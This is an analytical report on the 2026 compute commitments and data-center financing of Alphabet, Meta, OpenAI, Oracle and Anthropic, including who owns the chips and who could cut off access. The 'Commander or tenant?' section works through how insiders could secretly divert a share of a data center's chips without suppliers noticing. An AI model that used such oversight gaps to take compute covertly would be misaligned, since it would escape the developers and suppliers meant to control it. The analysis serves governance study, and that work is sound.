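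Alphabet also could not hide spending as much as the high estimate. Suppliers would notice within weeks that orders had stopped, and investors would see the cash leave in the next quarterly report. The directors would have to approve the spending, and in effect the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, would too, because together they hold about half the votes. Smaller sums would be easier to hide. Alphabet spent $8.4 billion on sales and marketing in the second quarter alone, so an extra billion dollars a year for some political purpose would raise the annual rate of that spending by about 3 percent.

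Alphabet could raise a few tens of billions of dollars quickly. At the end of June, it had an unused program for selling up to $25 billion of commercial paper, which is short-term unsecured debt that a company with good credit can sell within days. It also had about $10 billion of unused credit lines.

### Meta has less room

Meta entered the fourth quarter with thinner margins. Meta (2026) reported in October that its costs had risen 68 percent from a year earlier and its operating income had fallen 37 percent to $13.0 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026), capital spending was $34.9 billion and free cash flow was negative $2.12 billion, down from $784 million in the second quarter. Operations must therefore have brought in about $32.8 billion. At the end of June, Meta had $83.7 billion of long-term debt.

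Meta's commitments have roughly doubled in six months. In a note to its March accounts, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), Meta reported $237.7 billion of contracts it could not cancel and $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun. By the end of September, the contracts had risen to $454.5 billion and the leases to $355.7 billion. The contracts cover rented cloud capacity, servers, networking gear, energy and hardware for Meta's virtual-reality division.

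Of that $454.5 billion, $167.3 billion falls due between October 2026 and the end of 2027. At the third quarter's rate, Meta's operations would bring in about $164 billion over the same 15 months. So if Meta keeps building as planned, it will have no cash to spare unless it raises money or draws on its savings.

A more generous estimate assumes that Meta limits its capital spending to what it has already signed for. It also excludes cloud and energy bills, because cash from operations is already net of them. If these bills make up a third of the $167 billion, Meta would need about $112 billion for equipment, leaving $52 billion over 15 months. Meta would have to pay dividends and legal penalties from that, including the $25 billion New Mexico judgment if it survives appeal. Cancelling orders would not help much, because Meta's total includes only contracts it cannot cancel.

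### How the Hyperion campus works

The Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is the best-known example of how Meta builds without borrowing in its own name. Under the financing Meta announced in October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 percent of the special-purpose company that owns the campus, and Meta owns 20 percent. The special-purpose company pays for the buildings and for long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment, which are expected to cost about $27 billion in total.

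Most of the money comes from bonds that mature in 2049 and pay about 6.6 percent interest. The bond manager Pimco bought the largest share. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta, because investors are relying mainly on Meta's promises. Meta could probably have borrowed at a lower rate in its own name, but this arrangement puts less debt on its balance sheet and gives it the right to leave.

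That right comes from the four-year lease. Meta could stay for roughly the life of the bonds by using all its options to extend, but an investor lending until 2049 would not normally accept a tenant who could leave in 2033. The residual-value guarantee protects investors against that risk for the first 16 years of operation, up to a cap.

Meta also manages the construction and the property. The special-purpose company owns the building shell, the power equipment and the cooling, while Meta supplies the servers and chips. Day to day, Blue Owl is more like a landlord than a partner who could turn the machines off.

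Fitzgerald describes a similar project in Texas, where Meta's lease begins in 2028. Meta owns 20 percent of both projects and has promised to invest $8.2 billion, which is 20 percent of their combined expected cost of $41 billion. Hyperion accounts for $27 billion of that cost, leaving about $14 billion for the Texas campus. Outside investors and lenders therefore provide about $33 billion for the two sites, and Meta pays them back over time through rent.

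### If Meta walked away

Suppose Meta decides in 2033 not to renew the Hyperion lease. The rent stops, but the special-purpose company still owes interest and principal on its bonds for another 16 years. It has to find a new tenant or sell the campus.

If the agreed value in 2033 were $25 billion (an invented figure) and the campus were worth only $10 billion, Meta would pay the $15 billion difference, as long as this was within the cap. The payment would go toward the bonds, along with whatever the campus brought in. The owners would be paid last, so Blue Owl's funds could lose most of their investment and Meta could also lose its 20 percent stake. If the campus were worth $30 billion, Meta would owe nothing under the guarantee and would share in any surplus as an owner.

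Leaving therefore costs Meta little when data centers are scarce but a lot during a glut. Meta is much more likely to want to leave during a glut, because its own need for computers has fallen or it can rent them elsewhere for less. The guarantee, which Meta considers unlikely to cost it anything, could require it to pay many billions of dollars in the same year that its other AI investments lose value. Lenders want the guarantee because it leaves much of the risk of a slump with Meta.

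Meta would not get cash for other purposes by leaving the data center, because the sale proceeds would go to bondholders first. As long as it stays, Meta decides what runs on the chips inside, without having to tell Blue Owl or the bondholders.

### Selling shares without giving up control

In October 2026 Meta launched a $35 billion stock sale and planned to follow it with a $60 billion share program, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). The stock sale is slightly larger than what Meta's operations bring in during a quarter.

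For Meta's management, selling shares has an advantage over borrowing because Meta never has to repay the money. Share sales often reduce founders' control, but at Meta the effect would be small. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April. Class B shares carry ten votes each, which gives them about 61 percent of the votes, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns nearly all of them. If Meta sold the full $95 billion as Class A shares at $500 each, it would issue 190 million new shares, and the Class B share of the votes would fall to about 59 percent.

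The buyers would thus pay $95 billion and still be unable to outvote Zuckerberg on anything decided by a simple majority. They could sue if he plainly misused the money, and they could refuse to buy more shares later. The threat of refusal matters to a company with Meta's expenses, but only while it needs to keep raising money.

### Three trillion dollars of promises

Other large technology companies are in a similar position to Alphabet and Meta. Combined free cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell to $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, from $209.1 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. It had been $150.6 billion as recently as June. Amazon's figure was negative $42.4 billion and Alphabet's was $19.7 billion, which leaves about $85 billion for Microsoft and Meta combined. In the third quarter, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow.

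By late October, Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments at these four companies and Oracle, the technology site The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The count covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some items unrelated to AI. In August, the Wall Street Journal had counted about the same total, but across nine companies.

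Three of the companies account for most of it, judging by the September filings that Sean summarizes.

| September 30, 2026 | Purchase commitments ($ billion) | Leases not begun ($ billion) | Purchases due soon ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | 924 | 131 | 213 within 12 months |
| Meta | 455 | 356 | 167 by the end of 2027 |
| Amazon | 254 | 165 | 78 by the end of 2027, for property and equipment only |

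These add up to about $2.3 trillion, which would leave at least $700 billion for Microsoft and Oracle if Bloomberg counted the same items. The total is only a rough guide, because the three companies count commitments differently. It also combines payments for servers due next month with rent due in the 2050s. Less than a quarter of Alphabet's purchase commitments fall due within a year, and comparing all $3 trillion with one year's income would wrongly suggest that the companies are close to bankruptcy.

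### Are the companies flexible or locked in?

The first argument that Alphabet remains flexible is that it can borrow to change direction, so it does not need spare cash on hand. In early 2026 it borrowed $20 billion in dollars at an average interest rate of 4.8 percent, and it raised money in five other currencies in the first half of the year. One of its bonds matures in 2126, and lenders would probably not have bought it if they were worried about Alphabet.

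Demand for computing also helps, because a company that ordered too many servers could probably rent them out. Google's cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and Amazon's cloud division has sold its capacity into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN. At least one contract already provides for such resale. Meta may owe a cloud provider up to $14.7 billion over five years, but the amount shrinks if the provider sells the capacity to other customers.

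Deliveries are also staggered, so a company's obligations would fall every quarter if it stopped signing contracts today, and most of its chips would reach the end of their expected lives within about six years. On this view, the $3 trillion consists of orders that management can stop adding to at any time.

By contrast, Jim Fontanelli, an analyst at the research firm Arete, expects the four largest spenders to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate in cash, Saxena (2026) reported in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*. His spending forecast may be too low, because the companies' plans for 2026 and the $1 trillion Fitzgerald expects for 2027 already add up to nearly $1.8 trillion. Companies that need outside money to finish their projects cannot easily go against the wishes of the people who supply it.

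Investors have already shown some impatience with Alphabet's spending. Its shares fell 12.64 percent the day after its October results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Estimates of the lost market value that day ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion, far more than the high estimate of what Alphabet could redirect in a year. That spending was on data centers that serve paying customers, and investors would presumably react worse to a project with no revenue. The lower share price also makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares.

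Resale is also a limited way out of these commitments, because it depends on demand from other companies, which are all building capacity at the same time. If demand dropped, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would all be trying to rent out spare servers while still owing minimum payments for power and paying out on guarantees.

Both sides are partly right, mainly because they have different years in mind. While credit is easy and computers are scarce, both companies have considerable flexibility, Alphabet more than Meta. In a slump they would lose much of it within a few quarters. Even in a good year, most of that flexibility is the ability to slow down, resell or build for different customers. Taking $100 billion out of AI altogether would mean breaking with suppliers, customers and investors at once, though moving $1 billion would hardly disturb them.

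## Stargate: who owns and controls OpenAI's data centers

Unlike Alphabet and Meta, OpenAI owns little of the data center infrastructure it uses. It spent $46 million on property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, about as much as Alphabet now spends in two hours. Yet it uses a campus in Abilene, Texas, that ranks third in the world by power, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers by satellite. OpenAI has also signed up for several larger sites, and it calls them all Stargate. Other companies own the land, the buildings and, so far, the chips.

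### What the partners announced and what exists

President Trump presented Stargate at the White House in January 2025 alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project* described it that week as a $100 billion joint venture. That was the first installment of the $500 billion the partners intended to invest in American data centers over four years. OpenAI has since described the pledge as 10 gigawatts of capacity. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, were to invest equity.

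Stargate was to be privately funded, although *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), a notice about the Abilene deal by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, called it a federal government initiative. The joint venture itself built little. When Oracle agreed in July 2025 to develop another 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI, the deal was apparently outside the venture and did not involve SoftBank, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*.

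The table lists the American sites. Most of the capacities and owners come from Epoch AI's April survey, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The status column includes newer information where it exists.

| Site | Planned power (GW) | Developer | Planned chip owner | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Crusoe | Oracle | Mostly or fully running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Vantage | Oracle | First chips due around the end of 2026 |
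| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | STACK | Oracle | Under construction |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SB Energy (SoftBank) | SoftBank | Under construction |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Vantage | Oracle | Under construction |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Related Digital | Oracle | Under construction |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Some land cleared by April |
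| Pike County, Ohio | 10 | SB Energy | Not announced | Construction not begun by September |

The first seven sites would together draw over 9 gigawatts, roughly what New York City uses at its peak. Only Abilene was running by November 2026, so about an eighth of the promised 10 gigawatts existed.

Even Abilene's capacity is a little uncertain. Of its 1.2 gigawatts, 824 megawatts go to the computers, and cooling and other equipment use most of the rest. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two started up around November 1, but Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete" on November 20. All eight buildings together would have the computing power of about a million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use for comparison. That is about 5 percent of the world's AI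 computing power at the end of 2025.

Announcements about Stargate mostly give planned sums, so the amount spent has to be estimated from several sources. Epoch AI puts the cost of Abilene, including chips, at $31.2 billion. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the buildings would cost $15 billion and the chips about $40 billion, a total of about $55 billion. These figures put Abilene at 6 to 11 percent of Stargate's planned $500 billion. Developers have raised at least another $54 billion for the Shackelford County, Wisconsin and Michigan sites and are still spending it.

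### Abilene, layer by layer

Five sets of companies have a stake in Abilene. Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing* and Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake* describe the arrangement, which is clearest from the ground up.

| Layer | Who holds it | Who owes the holder money | If OpenAI stopped paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 900 acres of land | Lancium | The building owners (ground rent) | No direct effect |
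| Eight buildings | Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital | Oracle (rent for 15 years) | Oracle would still owe the rent |
| About $9.6 billion of loans | JPMorgan | The building owners | No direct effect while Oracle paid its rent |
| About 400,000 Nvidia chips | Oracle | OpenAI (fees for computing) | Oracle would lose its income from the chips |
| The right to use the chips | OpenAI | Nobody, apart from OpenAI's own customers | OpenAI could lose access |

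Lancium, backed by the investment firm Blackstone, also supplies the power infrastructure for the land. Crusoe began in 2018 as a cryptocurrency miner running on waste natural gas, and it had never built anything close to this size. Primary Digital, which was less than a year old, put in relatively little money but brought the developer, the lender and the tenant together.

The building owners contributed about $5 billion in cash, and JPMorgan lent most of the rest in two loans of $2.3 billion and a little over $7 billion. The bank was relying mainly on Oracle. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) describes a campus fully leased for the long term to one "Fortune 100 hyperscaler tenant" and does not mention OpenAI.

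Elon Musk's xAI planned to use the site before OpenAI did, but Musk lost patience with the pace of construction and built his own data center in Memphis. Microsoft, then OpenAI's main supplier, also declined to lease it.

### If OpenAI stopped paying

OpenAI's contract with Oracle is not public, so its grace periods and penalties are unknown, but related contracts show who would bear the first losses.

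If OpenAI missed its payments in 2028, Oracle could sue for the money and, at some point, shut OpenAI out of the machines. But Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings until about 2040, which comes to $1.5 billion a year assuming annual rent is a tenth of the construction cost. Oracle would also have to pay for $40 billion of chips whether or not anyone used them, which is nearly $7 billion a year when spread over six years.

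If OpenAI defaulted, Oracle would look for another customer. The chips are standard Nvidia products that any large AI developer could use, so if computing capacity were scarce, Oracle might find one within weeks. But a default, like a Meta exit from Hyperion, would most likely come in a slump, when customers would be harder to find.

JPMorgan and the building owners would lose money only if Oracle stopped paying as well. The bank could then normally take over the buildings and sell them, and any loss would come first out of the owners' $5 billion. Lancium would still have its land, and a new company would probably pay the ground rent.

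As long as OpenAI pays, it does not need approval from anyone else in this chain for what it runs. Its staff decide whether the chips train a model, answer customers' questions or do something else, and they can switch between these tasks within hours. According to Oracle's statement, OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Abilene. But OpenAI cannot sell the chips, borrow against them or move them.

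### The dispute over ownership

OpenAI wanted to own its data centers, because renting from cloud companies can cost more in the long run. Its investors balked at the upfront expense, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*, which draws on reporting by The Information. At the time, analysts projected that OpenAI could run out of cash by mid-2027. So OpenAI went back to its partners, and they argued for months about who would own the sites and who would control the systems inside.

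The hardest negotiation was with SoftBank over Milam County, where OpenAI had planned to build alone. After a long session at SoftBank's Tokyo headquarters, the two companies agreed that SoftBank would own and develop the site, while OpenAI would control the design and take a long lease. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy would build and operate the site, and that OpenAI and SoftBank would each invest $500 million in SB Energy.

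OpenAI then gave up or paused several projects. In March it and Oracle dropped an 800-to-900-megawatt expansion of Abilene, after talks over financing and changes in OpenAI's needs, according to PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026). Microsoft took the adjacent site instead. In April OpenAI put a British data center on hold, citing regulation and energy costs. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the only thing that had changed was "the financing environment for OpenAI". Microsoft also took over OpenAI's planned lease in Narvik, Norway, and OpenAI arranged to rent capacity there from Microsoft.

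By then OpenAI had abandoned the joint venture "in practice", according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. OpenAI called Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy". One person involved in the projects preferred Microsoft as a tenant because it was more creditworthy.

That preference partly explains who ended up owning the data centers. A landlord borrowing billions for a single building needs a tenant that lenders trust to pay rent for 15 years or more. OpenAI needed enormous amounts of computing but had no record of profit, so a company with better credit usually had to stand between it and the lenders.

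### The Ohio lease

In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio, on the site of a former uranium processing plant. SB Energy will own and operate the campus, which is far larger than any other Stargate site. OpenAI will take 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there, nearly ten times as much as at Abilene. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, and construction should run through 2032, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

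Nvidia provides the credit that OpenAI lacks. If OpenAI abandons the lease, and SB Energy finds no other tenant and has to sell the site, Nvidia will reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the shortfall in value. The arrangement resembles Meta's residual-value guarantee at Hyperion, except that the chip supplier gives the guarantee instead of the tenant. Nvidia's guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option to extend it to the rest. Its exposure grows only as construction proceeds, and it had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

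In return, Nvidia will be the exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment at the campus, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has developed its own chip with Broadcom, but under the current terms it could not install that chip in the Ohio buildings.

SB Energy is an untested landlord. It began as a solar and battery developer, and it says in its filing for a stock market listing that it has no data center in operation. It also warns in the filing that the projects may never be completed, Latitude Media (2026) reports. SB Energy does not expect to own the gas plant that would power the Ohio campus, and in September that plant had neither financing nor permits. The listing may be delayed to 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

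SB Energy gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, as part of the package that made OpenAI the main tenant at Milam County. The warrants were worth $3.6 billion in January 2026 and $5.5 billion by the end of June. SB Energy treats them as a discount on the rent, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. Citing the draft prospectus, 李 reported in *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证* that OpenAI can exercise the warrants in stages as SB Energy's market value reaches certain levels. SB Energy also warned in the draft prospectus that it depends materially on OpenAI and could suffer badly if OpenAI's finances deteriorated.

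### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities on March 31, 2026, according to The Information's review of its financial statements, summarized in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). It also had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly long-term deals to rent chips and data centers from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others.

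Lease liabilities look small partly because companies normally record a lease on the balance sheet only when the building is ready. OpenAI had already signed a lease for 1.2 gigawatts at Milam County, but it had not started.

The total has very likely grown since March. SB Energy expects $430 billion of revenue from contracts for 8.8 gigawatts of data centers, and the Ohio lease covers 8 gigawatts of that. If revenue is proportional to capacity, the Ohio lease adds about $390 billion over 20 years and brings OpenAI's total commitments above $1 trillion. This estimate is rough because OpenAI has since paid some bills and may have renegotiated other contracts.

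OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, up 77 percent from a year earlier. Its contract with Oracle is reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, an average of $60 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by about a fifth to cover that average, and the company also has to pay Microsoft, Amazon, SB Energy and its own staff.

Investors are covering the gap for now. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and in November it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, with up to $9 billion more to come (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The $11 billion diluted existing shareholders by less than 1 percent and would cover only about two months of payments to Oracle at the contract's average rate.

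Cash is the main asset of its own that OpenAI could redirect to another purpose. It could move a few billion dollars within days if the directors agreed or were not consulted. But OpenAI needs new money every year, so it has to show prospective investors how it spent the last round. After the stock market listing planned for 2027, it will also have to publish quarterly accounts.

### How the risk moved to Oracle

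Oracle has taken on much of the borrowing that OpenAI avoided. It buys the chips for five of the sites in the table and signs long leases on the buildings. Oracle owes some of the debt itself, and some is owed by developers who rely on the rent Oracle pays.

The largest developer loan went to Vantage. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that banks led by JPMorgan and Mitsubishi UFJ were arranging $38 billion for two Vantage campuses, about $23 billion for Shackelford County and $15 billion for Port Washington. Vantage's project companies owe the money and repay it with Oracle's rent.

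The Michigan site was harder to finance. Blue Owl, Oracle's partner at Abilene, decided in December 2025 not to invest equity in the Saline Township site, and Oracle's shares fell (Bloomberg, *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge*, 2025). The site's developer closed a $16 billion financing four months later, after stop-and-start talks with investors. Pimco bought about $10 billion of the $14 billion in bonds, according to Ranasinghe's *Oracle Wraps Up $16Bn Financing For Michigan Data Center* (2026). Pimco was also the largest buyer of the bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus, so one bond manager now has a large claim on the data centers of two competing AI developers.

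Oracle's free cash flow was about negative $10 billion in the quarter to November 2025. It planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during 2026 by borrowing and selling shares, and finished in November with a sale of $20 billion in debt and equity. A few weeks later, Oracle announced that it had secured all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract and that any media reports to the contrary were wrong, but it did not specify which reports it meant. Its shares rose as much as 3.3 percent in after-hours trading, according to The Next Web's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded and pre-empts media reports* (2026).

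Oracle gets part of its funding through vendor financing, in which suppliers let a customer pay later or lend it the purchase price. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year (December 2027 to May 2028), so it will probably keep spending more than it takes in for at least another year.

"Fully funded" here means only that Oracle can finish building what it promised OpenAI. Whether Oracle gets its money back depends on OpenAI paying $300 billion, mostly out of revenue it does not yet have.

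### What Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank can claim

Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, though later funding rounds have probably reduced that. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The two companies have since ended their exclusivity agreement, but Microsoft will continue to receive a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would be one of its creditors for any unpaid bills, and its stake in OpenAI would be worth only what remained after all other claims were paid.

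SoftBank owns shares in OpenAI and controls SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord in Milam County, Texas, and Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and SB Energy, sells the chips for both sites and guarantees part of the Ohio site's value. OpenAI holds shares and warrants in SB Energy, which has promised to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services by 2028. If OpenAI got into trouble, these holdings would all lose value at once.

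None of the three investors can order OpenAI to change course, because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. But when the nonprofit's board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow. Nearly all of the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Although Microsoft had no seat on the board at the time, it had the computers the staff would need to continue their work elsewhere.

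Investors can also release money in stages. Amazon pledged $50 billion to OpenAI in February 2026 but held back $35 billion of it until OpenAI met certain conditions.

### Commander or tenant?

On one reading, ownership hardly matters. OpenAI can use computing power equivalent to about a million H100s at Abilene alone, more than most states could assemble, and it obtained this without buying a building. Its suppliers also depend heavily on it. Oracle has borrowed for years ahead on the basis of its OpenAI contract, and SB Energy would have almost no data center business without OpenAI. A supplier that cut OpenAI off would lose its main source of future income.

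This reading is most convincing for secret misuse. Suppose a few insiders diverted a tenth of Abilene's chips to their own project for a month. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the computing time would be worth about $150 million. Oracle would see normal power use and receive its normal fee. Other OpenAI employees, who are usually short of chips, would be the most likely to notice.

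The other interpretation is that OpenAI is a tenant whose suppliers can shut it out. Oracle owns the chips and could block OpenAI's access within hours. Its standard cloud terms let it suspend customers it believes are using the service for an illegal act, though OpenAI's negotiated contract may differ. Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder and chairman, owns about 40 percent of the company, so a few people could probably decide quickly to cut OpenAI off.

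This reading is more plausible in an open confrontation, such as OpenAI defying a court or a government. Oracle would then have to weigh its commercial interest in keeping OpenAI as a customer against the risk of being punished alongside it. OpenAI could switch to machines at Microsoft, Amazon and its other suppliers, but those companies would face the same pressure.

So far, suppliers and lenders have mostly refused to give OpenAI more, and none is known to have shut off machines that OpenAI was already using. OpenAI lost the Abilene expansion and the Norwegian lease to a more creditworthy company, but kept the eight buildings it had. This is not very reassuring for anyone worried about a sudden misuse of AI, because the companies that could stop OpenAI have little ability to see what it is doing and strong reasons to keep it running.

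The Ohio project could give OpenAI still more control over its computing capacity. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, but SB Energy supplies only the buildings, power and cooling, and its customers bring their own servers, according to Quartr's summary of the filing. OpenAI, or a partner acting for it, will have to find hundreds of billions of dollars for Nvidia chips. If OpenAI bought them outright, it would own a large part of its computing capacity for the first time, and only the landlord and the power supplier could physically stop it from using them. It is much more likely to borrow or lease, and the financiers would then probably insist on a right to repossess the chips if it failed to pay.

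## Anthropic's rented computing capacity and SpaceX as its landlord

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents nearly all its computers, as OpenAI does, but Anthropic has had to publish many of the terms. In October 2026 it filed a share prospectus with 33 exhibits, including contracts with several suppliers. It amended the prospectus three times before listing on the Nasdaq on November 19. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price, and the company was briefly valued at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

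Anthropic redacted chip prices and the revenue targets tied to some of its funding, but its filings are still the fullest public record of what a frontier developer owes.

### How much Anthropic owes

The first version of the prospectus left the total blank. Readers' estimates ranged from at least $542 billion in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) to roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The first amendment put purchase and lease obligations at $895.4 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The second, on November 10, raised the figure to $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing. This table is based on the schedule in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

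| Period | Due ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | About 449 | 30 |

The first year's bill is slightly more than France's military spending in 2025, and the average annual bill for the next three years is slightly more than Germany's.

Anthropic made most of these commitments in the first half of 2026. When 2025 ended, it had promised to buy $54.6 billion of goods and services and had signed $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun. By June 30, 2026, the purchases had grown to about $265.6 billion and the leases to $321.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

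Anthropic reserves computing capacity so far ahead partly because renting it at short notice costs much more. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, the main reason it went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic risks losing customers to competitors if it reserves too little capacity, but that its revenue may not cover the bills if it reserves too much. He said the company plans around a pessimistic growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

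### The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Anthropic's three largest cloud contracts with minimum payments add up to $276.2 billion. The table combines the updated sums from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) with the terms from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). It also includes SpaceX for contrast.

| Supplier | Sum ($ billion) | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
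| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least 121.3 | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | May 2033 | The same, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after early 2027 |

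As in other take-or-pay contracts, Anthropic owes the first three sums "regardless of actual usage", subject to certain adjustments. It would still owe them if demand for Claude fell or another supplier made a better offer.

The contracts protect Anthropic against late delivery because, as Sean notes, it pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity. If Google finished a data center a year late, much of the payment would presumably be delayed too.

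*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to the four suppliers. That total includes $120.5 billion for SpaceX, a maximum that assumes the deal runs its full length, so adding it to the other commitments is misleading. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which should be in December 2026. If it gave notice at the first opportunity, it would probably pay between $15 billion and $22 billion from December on.

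Computing on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, is estimated to cost a further $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031. In October, Anthropic left this estimate out of its table of commitments because the amount depends on prices and how much capacity arrives.

### Next year's bills, revenue and cash

The $70.7 billion due within twelve months averages $17.7 billion a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47 percent from the second quarter. At that rate of sales, payments to suppliers and landlords would use up all of its revenue, leaving none for staff.

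Anthropic's customers can also cancel their spending much more easily than Anthropic can cancel its own bills. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn notes that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed by contract to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Alphabet, by comparison, has a backlog of $567.7 billion.

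Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash, by Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, after raising $141 billion in its history. Existing shareholders sold a small part of the shares in the November listing, so the company itself received perhaps $79 billion, which would bring its cash to about $210 billion. Alphabet probably holds less, around $180 billion, but its operations bring in far more every quarter than Anthropic's.

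If Anthropic stopped growing, it would run out of money in the middle of 2030. This assumes that revenue stays at $68 billion a year, staff and other costs come to $20 billion, and Anthropic buys only the computing it has already promised to buy. It would lose about $23 billion in the first year and $69 billion a year after that. If it took out $100 billion for some other purpose at the start, it would run out around the beginning of 2029.

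These figures are rough, and a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year is unlikely to stop growing suddenly. But the figures suggest that Anthropic, which owns almost no buildings or chips, could in principle redirect tens of billions of dollars and still make all its payments for at least two years.

It would need its directors' agreement. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote through a single special share, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026). But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under proxies they cannot revoke.

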